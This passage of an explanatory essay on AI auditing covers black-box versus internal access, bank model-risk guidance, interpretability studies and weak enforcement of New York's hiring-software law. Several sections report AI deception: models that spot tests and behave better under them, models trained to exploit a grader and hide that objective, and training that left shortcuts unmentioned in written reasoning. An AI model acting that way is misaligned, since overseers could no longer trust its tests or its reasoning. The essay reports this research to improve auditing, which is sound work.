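A secure enclave, a closed computing environment, can in principle protect both sides. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, an auditing institute that has worked with Google DeepMind, promotes an enclave as a middle ground between sharing everything and sharing nothing. Carly Tryens, writing for AVERI, complains that rules require audits to be secure and private but give little guidance on how. The rules on access are vague too. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and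 colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

### The case for testing from outside

Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur, two computer scientists, argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that black-box testing is the minimum an auditor needs. They say an auditor who has only the training data, the training method or the model's design can't reach firm conclusions about how the model will behave. Developers can train many different models from the same data, and those models may differ in accuracy and fairness, so only the finished model provides direct evidence about the system people will use.

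Facebook's news feed is an example. Around 2017, one formula behind the feed gave reactions such as the angry-face emoji five times as much weight as likes. Facebook's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who read the formula in 2017 could have asked Facebook to justify it, but would have had to look at actual feeds to find out how it changed what people saw.

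Black-box testing also has practical advantages. A regulator can run the same test on products from ten vendors, however each one works, and repeat it after an update. The auditor can try situations that haven't happened yet, and doesn't necessarily need expertise in machine learning. The vendor reveals less about its technology. Cen and Alur compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car without inspecting every component. They think auditors often don't need access to everything a developer did, because nobody can tailor a large-scale audit to every system.

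Medicine partly supports this view. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and a good clinical trial can justify using a drug whose mechanism is unknown. But a drug's chemistry stays the same from one hospital to the next, and human bodies change slowly. An X-ray program's answers can depend on which machine took the image, and the vendor may replace the program next year. A trial of the program may therefore not hold for another hospital or a later version, which makes it a much weaker substitute for understanding than a drug trial is.

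Apollo Research (2026) warns that some advanced language models can distinguish a test from real use and may behave more safely when tested. A deceptive model with this ability could pass every black-box test and then behave differently with customers. That undermines the main advantage of black-box testing, which is that it measures what the system actually does. This is a serious problem for a chatbot with access to hospital records, but probably not for a program that only scores X-rays.

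The two positions differ less than they seem to. Cen and Alur accept that black-box testing isn't always enough. It can't establish what a developer intended or whether the developer followed good practice, and intent often matters under American law when assigning blame. Casper and colleagues still want auditors to test behaviour. The two sides still disagree about how much more access an auditor should get by default.

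Cen and Alur would decide this by treating an audit as a statistical test that, like a trial, starts with a presumption. The triage software missed 3 of 100 emergencies, in a test too small to show whether it met the 5% limit. With that result, the software stays on sale if the law presumes it is acceptable, because the auditor hasn't proved otherwise, but the vendor can't sell it if the law presumes it is unacceptable. The side with the burden of proof has to find better evidence, so a vendor that bears the burden has a good reason to open its files. For high-stakes uses, putting the burden on the vendor seems right, since the vendor knows most about the software and can most easily find out more.

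### Why access is not evidence

AI companies have promised outsiders much more access. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators and give them the same access as employees, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give the assessors less access than Altman promised.

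The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a fair warning about these promises. An evaluator could spend a month inside a company, read every file and still have no evidence about whether its model gives safe medical advice. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what somebody is claiming, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim.

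Suppose a vendor claims that its software detects COVID-19 from the lungs. An auditor with white-box access makes saliency maps of 20 images to see which parts influenced the answer, and the maps highlight the lungs. This is weak evidence for the claim, because the maps in the COVID-19 study sometimes highlighted the lungs even in models that relied heavily on markers. Covering the markers on a few hundred images and counting how many answers changed would give better evidence and require only black-box access.

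The terms of access also affect how far a reader can trust the findings. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), outside testing of advanced models depends on companies giving access voluntarily, and one interviewee said testers therefore have to stay on good terms with the companies. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from evaluators and researchers with more than 100 signatories, calls for full editorial control, no payment that depends on the findings, and disclosure of what access the evaluators had. Disclosure is particularly important when an audit finds nothing wrong, because the reader needs to know what the auditor was able to examine.

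An auditor with complete access to a model can still miss the most important part of the system. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers everywhere staff use the model. Apollo says it is working towards becoming an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit if companies accepted this argument. But the argument also applies to hospitals. Examining the Epic model's weights would not have shown that doctors were already treating most of the sepsis patients it flagged.

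### What banks have had to check since 2011

American bank supervisors began asking about the reasoning behind models long before the current interest in AI audits. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7, on the risks of relying on models. It called on banks to review a model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its method and assumptions make sense for its purpose, and to compare its predictions with what happened.

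Suppose a bank builds a model of mortgage defaults from years in which house prices only rose. The model might predict defaults in those years almost perfectly, because a borrower in trouble could sell the house and repay the loan. Comparing its predictions with results would reveal nothing wrong until prices fell. A reviewer who asked whether its predictions depended on rising prices could find the problem years earlier. As with a model used in a new hospital, the past results don't cover the conditions in which the model might fail.

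On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance and rescinded several related documents, including the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit scoring, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the new guidance still covers checks on conceptual soundness and on outcomes, including for products bought from vendors. But the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for ignoring it. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

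The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes this for leaving banks to work out the problems themselves. The exclusion is understandable, since nobody can yet review a large language model's reasoning the way an economist reviews a mortgage model. But it means the guidance calls for understanding only where understanding is fairly easy to get, and doesn't cover the models that banks understand least. In April the agencies said they planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

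Bank guidance is decent evidence that regulators can ask for this kind of review without banning complicated models, but it doesn't show that the reviews prevent losses. Showing that would require comparing banks that did the reviews well with banks that didn't.

### Which understanding for which claim?

"Understanding the system" can mean knowing its mechanism, its data, its deployment or the domain in which it works. Few auditors know all four well, and most claims don't require them to. For the X-ray software, the requirements might look like this:

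| Claim | What the auditor most needs to understand | Access that might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| It misses fewer than 5% of pneumonia cases at this hospital | The domain, to decide who really had pneumonia | Black-box |
| It will work at a hospital with different machines | The data, to know which machines the training images came from | Black-box and outside-the-box |
| It does not rely on markers or the patient's sex | The mechanism, to know what influences its answers | White-box, with black-box experiments to confirm the results |
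| Patients get treatment sooner because of it | The deployment, to know what staff do with its answers | Outside-the-box, with visits to the wards |
| The vendor took reasonable care | The data and the vendor's own tests | Outside-the-box |

The first claim is the narrowest, and an auditor can check it without knowing how the software works. The further a claim extends beyond the tested cases, the more it helps to know the mechanism. A vendor can therefore reveal less if it claims less. If the vendor sells the software only for one type of X-ray machine, and hospitals test it on their own patients first, an auditor needs to know much less about how it works than if the vendor promises that the software will work anywhere.

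How much understanding an auditor should demand also depends on what happens when the software fails. If nobody will check its answers before a patient goes home, the auditor should insist on knowing why those answers are usually right.

A hospital without machine-learning experts can still ask where the vendor got its images of ill and healthy patients. If the two sets came from different places, the vendor should have to show that the software's answers stay the same when whatever differs between those places is swapped or covered in the images. If the vendor refuses to say where the images came from, the hospital should put little trust in test results from other sites. It would then have to test the software on its own patients, and test it again whenever it replaced an X-ray machine.

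## How far can auditors understand a large model today?

An auditor can find out whether X-ray software relies on markers by covering them and seeing whether the answers change. This is much harder with a large language model, because almost anything in a text could affect its answer and nobody can guess every possibility. *Unlocking AI understanding*, an information sheet from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says that "nobody understands how large language models work". But researchers have tools for understanding parts of them, and several teams have recently measured how much those tools help an auditor.

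### What interpretability tools do

A language model produces large sets of internal numbers, called activations, as it processes text. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in these numbers, called features, that track a concept.

To study the hospital software that summarises patient notes, a researcher could record the model's activations on thousands of notes and find a feature that is active when a note mentions an allergy and inactive otherwise. This is only a correlation, since the feature might track only the heading "Allergies". The researcher could then switch the feature off and check the summaries. If this removes allergies from 60% of them, and switching off a random feature removes allergies from 1%, the model probably uses the first feature to include allergies in its summaries.

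There are several ways to look for features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into a short list of active features, which people or another AI model label. An activation oracle is a language model that answers plain-English questions about another model's activations. A lens translates activations into words the model is close to producing. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) used a new kind of lens to find reasoning steps that did not appear in a model's output. Steering adds a pattern to the activations to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction.

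### The search for a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a fault planted in a language model. They trained the model to seek high scores from the automated grader used in its training, even when that meant exploiting the grader's flaws, and then trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three of them found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

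*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes one successful method, which was to use a sparse autoencoder and inspect which features became active. Marks and colleagues also introduced a method that doesn't require access to the model's internals. The auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal things the model learned in training but leaves out of its replies.

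The three successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages. The extra access probably helped, but four teams are too few to show how much. With three successes in four attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 19% to 99%. The experiment also doesn't show how much of any benefit came from looking inside the model and how much came from reading its training data.

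### How often do auditing agents succeed?

Skilled human auditors are scarce, and they can't repeat a test once they know the answer, so researchers have begun to use AI agents instead. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained the models not to reveal the behaviour when asked. An agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess was right.

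| What the agent could use | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus having the model continue passages that a second AI model had started | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all worked from outside the model. Tools that read or changed models' internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. They made almost no difference on another group, and they made the agent perform slightly worse on the models trained most strongly against disclosure. Steering towards honesty did harm because it often produced false admissions of faults, which wasted the agent's time.

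Internal tools sometimes helped a lot. In ordinary conversation, the agent discovered one model's planted scepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8, because the tool showed features related to AI governance and the agent then asked about AI policy. But with two of the outside tools, the agent discovered it in 15.

An auditor could not count on even a 58% success rate, because a real client would want one finding rather than ten guesses. Every model in the test also had a planted behaviour, so the test didn't measure how often the agent would report a fault in a model that had none. However, the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than today's best models, and a stronger agent might do better.

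These rates limit what an auditor can conclude from finding nothing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour of this kind. If audits catch 58% of such behaviours and never raise a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4.5%. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all the tools was 22.2%. At that rate, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8%.

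Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food, in small models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but the success of the internal tools still varied greatly from model to model. The quirks were often hardest to find when the researchers had worked them into the model's original training data, which is probably closer to how real faults arise. Success rates from tests like AuditBench are therefore an unreliable guide to how auditors would do on a commercial model.

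### Do internal tools add anything to ordinary tests?

Sometimes an auditor could just ask the model for its reasons. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) examined when that is enough. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using ten facts and a hidden rule. Some models explained their decisions truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some gave confident but false ones. An agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

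Reading the explanations worked at least as well as any internal tool when the explanations were true. When they were false or missing, the best internal tools improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, but several others, including sparse autoencoders, gave no reliable benefit. The tools that helped measured which facts would change the decision, while the others mostly showed which facts the model had read. In the hospital's software, an allergy feature might be active because the notes mention penicillin, even when the model is about to leave the allergy out of the summary.

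*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examines faults that nobody had planted. In one example, an open model from Google said that a line of code produces numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually produces numbers from 2 to 11. The model got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min", and these names had misled the model. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts. Finding the cause did not require access to the model's internals, and an AI agent can carry out this kind of investigation for about $1 to $2.

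The researchers then gave agents a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter the model's behaviour. None of the three tools tested for reading the model's internals improved the agents' predictions. The tools' output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. One tool, which describes activations in plain English, stated the connection for only 0.6% of the changes that altered behaviour. The negative result is more convincing because Karvonen also led the development of activation oracles, one of the tools that failed.

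The agents in this study could read the model's internals but not alter them, so the results aren't evidence against experiments that switch features on and off. They do suggest that it makes sense for auditors to use internal tools first to form hypotheses about what might be wrong, then test those hypotheses by changing the input.

### Does each neuron have one meaning?

Auditing a model's internals would be easier if each neuron, one of the small units that make up a network, responded to only one kind of thing. Researchers long believed that most neurons did not. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Sparse autoencoders became popular because researchers hoped they would separate such mixtures.

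In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence. Cammarata estimates that in one open language model, about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and about 7% have two related jobs. Researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how strictly one defines a single job.

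Separate work at Anthropic supports the same conclusion. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron became active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it added "John". Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found that neurons can describe a model's workings about as compactly as a sparse autoencoder's features.

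Studying a model's own neurons could save auditors from having to train a second network before they start. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. They also found that most of the methods they examined for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appeared to hide it instead. Auditors could therefore use neurons, as well as retraining, to check a developer's claim to have removed such knowledge. However, neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

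Even a perfect list of what each neuron does would not tell an auditor what the model will do, because many neurons act together. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons for each token (a word or part of a word) in the parts of each layer they tested. The model predicted text almost as well as it did with all the neurons. At that rate, a 500-token patient summary would still involve 160,000 neuron activations per layer.

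*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) compared 23 open models and found that larger ones need more neurons for each token, but a smaller share of their total. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that outsiders don't know whether the findings apply to commercial models whose designs are secret.

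Anthropic's interpretability team, which has much better access to its models than most auditors will get, used to aim mainly to understand them fully. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December's *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses more on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Auditors shouldn't promise clients a full understanding that developers don't have.

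### How far can an auditor trust written reasoning?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. An auditor can read this reasoning without special tools, and it often reveals a fault that the answer alone would not. But training can change the written reasoning without fixing the model's behavior.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which sets out Google's approach to the safety of a new model, gives a good example. In a small training run that was not part of any product, a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a high score without properly doing the task) also affected the model's written reasoning. According to Google's safety card, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of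 shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start of training and 126 at the end. The number that appeared in its written reasoning would fall from about 89 to 80, while the number that didn't would rise from about 11 to 46. An auditor who relied on that reasoning would think the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Auditors should therefore ask developers whether any part of training rewarded or penalised the written reasoning, because auditors can't tell this from the reasoning itself.

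The problem may get worse as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An auditor who finds a shortcut mentioned in a model's reasoning has good reason to investigate, but learns much less from finding no mention of one.

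### What can an auditor conclude with partial understanding?

An auditor who only partly understands a model can still reach useful conclusions, provided that each one matches the evidence. For the hospital's summary software, with invented findings, they might look like this:

| What the auditor found | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|
| Serious omissions in 2 of 1,000 summaries of ordinary notes | This version omits serious facts from fewer than 1% of summaries of such notes |
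| Frequent omissions from notes longer than 50 pages, for unknown reasons | The hospital should not use the software on notes that long |
| Good results on adult wards, and a few dozen cases from the children's ward | The children's ward can try it if doctors check every summary at first |
| No sign of a hidden objective after two weeks of searching | No opinion on whether the model has one |

The first conclusion is narrow, but it covers something the hospital needs to know. For 2 omissions in 1,000, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 0.7%, so the auditor can support the claim that the omission rate is below the 1% limit without knowing how the model works.

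Limits on use work best when software or staff can enforce them. Software can reject notes longer than 50 pages but can't reliably identify "unusual patients". The hospital can also depend less on the model, for example by copying the allergy list straight from the patient's record into every summary. Nobody would then need to understand why the model sometimes leaves allergies out.

Monitoring can make up for some gaps in auditors' understanding of a model if staff notice errors quickly and can correct them. It is a poor substitute where the first error could kill someone or where nobody would notice it. A doctor reading a summary on a busy night, for example, may not notice that a fact is missing.

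Financial auditors "disclaim" an opinion when they can't get enough evidence to form one. AI auditors should do the same with claims such as "this model has no hidden objectives", and describe what they tried so that others can judge how hard they looked. Clients may not want to pay for an audit that ends in a disclaimer, and an auditor who disclaimed everything would be useless, so it makes sense to disclaim individual claims and give firm conclusions on the rest. A hospital can then decide whether it needs the unsupported claim to be true. It probably does if the model can order drugs, but the claim matters less if a doctor reads the full notes anyway.

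### Medicines that nobody fully understands

General anaesthetics are a more extreme case than aspirin, because doctors have used them since the 1840s and scientists still don't fully understand how they work. A vendor could reasonably ask why a hospital should expect more of a language model. This is a strong argument against banning every system whose mechanism is unknown, since the same rule would have kept anaesthetics out of operating theatres. But medicine accepts such drugs because of other evidence, which AI audits often lack.

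In a good drug trial, researchers choose the main outcome, dose, condition and kind of patient in advance, then compare patients randomly assigned to receive the drug or not. Many AI audits only count a system's errors, without finding out what would have happened if nobody had used it.

The hospital could run its own trial by randomly assigning doctors starting a shift to receive either a summary or only the full notes, then counting serious medication errors. If errors follow 2% of handovers without summaries and 1% with them, about 2,300 handovers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 200 handovers a day, the trial would take less than a month.

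The result would apply only to that use. A general-purpose model has no equivalent of a stated dose or condition, so a trial of patient summaries would be no evidence that the same model can safely recommend treatments. Doctors learned this after giving thalidomide to pregnant women in the late 1950s and early 1960s without good evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. Thousands of babies were born with severe birth defects.

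Unlike a drug, a model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. After a drug is approved, manufacturers must still report serious side effects, and regulators can withdraw it. Anaesthetics are checked even more closely, because an anaesthetist stays throughout the operation to watch the patient's breathing and heart rate and adjust the dose. A vendor who cites anaesthetics as a precedent should expect the hospital to ask who will supervise the model as closely.

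## What goes wrong when lawmakers write the requirements alone?

In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, the US Congress required drug companies to show that their products worked. It asked for "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies but left the Food and Drug Administration to define such a study, and the agency didn't publish detailed criteria until 1970. Lawmakers who want AI audits face a similar choice. They can write the details themselves, which is faster but takes knowledge they may not have, or leave them to somebody else and wait.

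### Three tasks

Writing an audit requirement involves deciding which harms are unacceptable, turning that decision into criteria an auditor can measure, and keeping the criteria current. For telephone triage software, these tasks raise quite different questions:

| Task | A question someone has to answer | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which harms are unacceptable | How many unnecessary trips to hospital are worth accepting to avoid one missed emergency? | What the public values and will pay for |
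| Writing measurable criteria | Who decides whether a caller had an emergency, and how many calls must the auditor check? | Medicine, statistics and how call centres work |
| Keeping the criteria current | Do the criteria still make sense if the software now holds a conversation instead of asking fixed questions? | What vendors are selling this year |

A legislature is well suited to deciding which harms are unacceptable. Testing can't determine how many wasted trips are as bad as one missed heart attack, and voters can remove legislators whose answer they dislike. Legislators can also state their answer as a number that engineers can use. If they decided that missing an emergency is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the formula used earlier for bail implies the software should flag every caller with more than about a 5% chance of an emergency.

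Few legislators know enough to write measurable criteria. A committee could easily agree that triage software must miss no more than 5% of emergencies, but it might not think to require the auditor to follow up with callers whom the software told to stay at home. Without that follow-up, the audit would leave out the most dangerous mistakes. Legislators can consult experts, but those most eager to advise them often have a commercial interest.

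Statutes also change slowly. In early 2020, a New York City council member sponsored the bill that became Local Law 144, the city's law on hiring software. The council passed it in late 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023, after two delays. By then ChatGPT had been available for seven months. The city's rule covers software that produces a "simplified output" such as a score or ranking, so an employer might argue that it doesn't cover a chatbot that writes a paragraph about each applicant.

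The tasks overlap because some choices that look technical are about values. Engineers who chose predictive parity over error rate balance for COMPAS would be deciding which kind of unfairness defendants must accept. Whoever writes the criteria should send such choices back to the legislature and explain their consequences.

### How New York decided which software to audit

New York's council never decided how much inequality is too much, which was the task it was best placed to do. The city's rules specify in detail how to calculate inequality, but employers largely decide for themselves whether they have to do the calculation.

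The law covers software used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". No vendor seems to offer a tool that fully replaces human discretion, so the law's reach depends on how "substantially assist" is interpreted. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) interpreted it narrowly, so software that advises a recruiter usually needs an audit only if it counts for more than any other factor in the decision.

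Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different legal duties. An employer that gives 40% of the weight to the software's score, 30% to a recruiter's rating and 30% to a work sample needs an audit. If it changes the weights to 33%, 34% and 33%, it probably doesn't need one, although nearly the same people would get interviews. Applicants cannot formally challenge the employer's judgement that the law does not apply.

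For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people who worked with the law and analysed the 46 public comments on DCWP's last draft of the rules. Civil society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" condition, warning that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep it, and it stayed. DCWP could not delete words from the statute, but it could presumably have defined them more broadly. Labour unions were poorly represented, and only a few comments explained what the details would mean for applicants.

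Some of the researchers had submitted comments themselves, and many of their interviewees were auditors, who would get more work from a broader law. Both groups had reasons to dislike the result. But the warnings were public, and the city had them about six months before it began enforcing the law.

Industry did not get everything it asked for. One hiring platform suggested letting an internal team do the audits, but the law still requires an independent auditor. A commenter in DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022) wanted to remove "data analytics" and "statistical modelling" from the definition of a covered tool, but the definition still includes both terms.

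### The "null compliance" study

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined what the law enabled a job applicant to find out. In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices telling applicants that an employer used such software. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit.

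An outsider can't tell whether an employer without a published audit doesn't use hiring software, has decided that its software isn't covered, or is breaking the law, so the share of employers with published audits isn't a compliance rate. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool was not covered.

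The survey of those 26 employers also found two audits that the students had missed. If the students had missed audits at the same rate among the other 365 employers, there would be about 28 more, which is more than the study found. The real number is likely to be smaller, because employers with an audit to show were probably more likely to reply. Most employers in the sample hire Cornell graduates, and shops or warehouses may behave differently. Still, if trained students struggled to find the audits, few applicants will find them.

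More audits have appeared since. A month after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had found 19, including five from vendors. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found 44 reports covering 116 audits, still very few for a city with many thousands of employers.

The published results look suspiciously good. Of 386 impact ratios in the first study, only nine were below 0.8. Chance alone should produce some low ratios, although employers had left out about a fifth of the ratios under the city's 2% exemption for small groups. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that many, and perhaps most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Another employer published an audit with two ratios below 0.8 and later took it down.

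An employer with a bad ratio has a reason not to publish it, because it could help someone sue for discrimination. Wright and colleagues calculate that breaking the city's law could cost at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and argue that a lawsuit could cost far more. That isn't always true, since one federal settlement they cite was for only $365,000. But the size of the fine hardly matters if the city is unlikely to impose it.

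### Two complaints in two years

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations. It received two complaints about hiring software between July 2023 and June 2025, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). The low number is weak evidence that employers were complying, because to complain, an applicant would have to know that software had scored them, that the law covered it and that the audit was missing.

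In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review that called DCWP's enforcement over those two years ineffective. The Comptroller's auditors phoned the city's 311 helpline to ask about hiring software, and 75% of their calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One operator told the caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

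The auditors also repeated DCWP's check of 32 companies and found at least 17 possible problems, where DCWP had found one. The comparison is good evidence that DCWP missed problems in published audits. It doesn't show how many employers failed to publish a required audit, because all 32 companies came from lists of employers known to have published one.

DCWP knew it lacked technical expertise and had arranged for the city's technology office to help. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that DCWP did not consistently use this help when deciding which tools the law covered. DCWP did not have to consult the office's experts, so having access to them did not solve the problem.

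It was also unclear whether DCWP could investigate without a complaint. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave it no power to do so. The Comptroller's auditors concluded that it could act on its own initiative but rarely did, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to fix its handling of complaints, consult the technology office and review audits more thoroughly. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the possible violations the auditors had found. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though such evidence would be hard to find by relying on complaints when few people complain.

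The city has since taken steps that make stricter enforcement more likely, though they aren't yet evidence that more employers comply. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, says DCWP has a bigger budget, more staff, a new research division and a new commissioner with a reputation for aggressive enforcement. It lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's priorities. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees, and a bill introduced in May would create an office in DCWP to receive complaints about AI.

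### Europe's unfinished standards

The EU's AI Act is clearer than Local Law 144 about which software it covers but much vaguer about what to measure. The European Commission lists CV-sorting software and credit scoring among the high-risk uses, so an employer can't avoid the rules by giving the software slightly less weight than an interview. But the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, without giving a figure for any use.

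This vagueness is partly deliberate, because no single figure would suit every use. The Act leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows these standards is presumed to meet the law. In principle, this lets lawmakers make the value choices and specialists work out the measurements.

The Commission asked the specialists for the standards in 2023, but the work was not finished in time for the start of the high-risk duties, which Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives as 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, duties for listed uses such as hiring would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that companies had enough support to comply, such as finished standards,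 and no later than 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices would have begun 12 months after confirmation, and no later than 2 August 2028.

The Parliament and the Council of the EU agreed on fixed dates instead. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the duties begin on the two final dates the Commission had proposed. The aim was to allow more time for standards, tools and guidelines.

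With fixed dates, companies know when to be ready, and those that help write the standards can no longer postpone their own duties by working slowly. However, the duties will now begin even if the standards are unfinished. A vendor of hiring software would then have to decide for itself what accuracy is appropriate, and a regulator who disagreed would have no official figure to cite. Even if the standards arrive on time, job applicants will have waited 16 months longer than under the original law, although other laws against discrimination still protect them.

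In the same package of amendments, legislators banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban takes effect in December 2026, a year before the hiring duties. Legislators could act quickly because they didn't need an agreed error rate or a set of test cases to decide that such software is unacceptable.

Illinois has had a smaller version of Europe's problem. Since January 2026, a state employment law (separate from the one on frontier developers) has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in employment decisions. The legislature left the timing and content of these notices to a state department. By mid-June the department had postponed its rules, according to Cunningham and Witt, so employers had to give notice without official instructions on how to do it.

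### The case for detailed statutes

These delays are a good argument for putting more detail in the statute itself. Another argument is that choices about values need democratic authority. If a standards committee decided that hiring software may select women at 0.8 times the rate of men, its members would be deciding how much inequality everyone else has to accept, and applicants could not vote them out.

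Vague laws also leave gaps that industry is well placed to fill, because a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting and comment on every draft. New York's experience supports this objection. The council left "substantially assist" undefined, and DCWP then defined it in a way that let many employers avoid the law's requirements.

Wright and colleagues therefore want a more detailed law. It would cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Employers would publish audits in a consistent format in one public repository. A city council could write these rules without knowing much about machine learning. Wright and colleagues also suggest a minimum impact ratio, though they admit that any figure would be arbitrary and blunt. A minimum ratio would be harder to get right because ratios for small groups are unstable.

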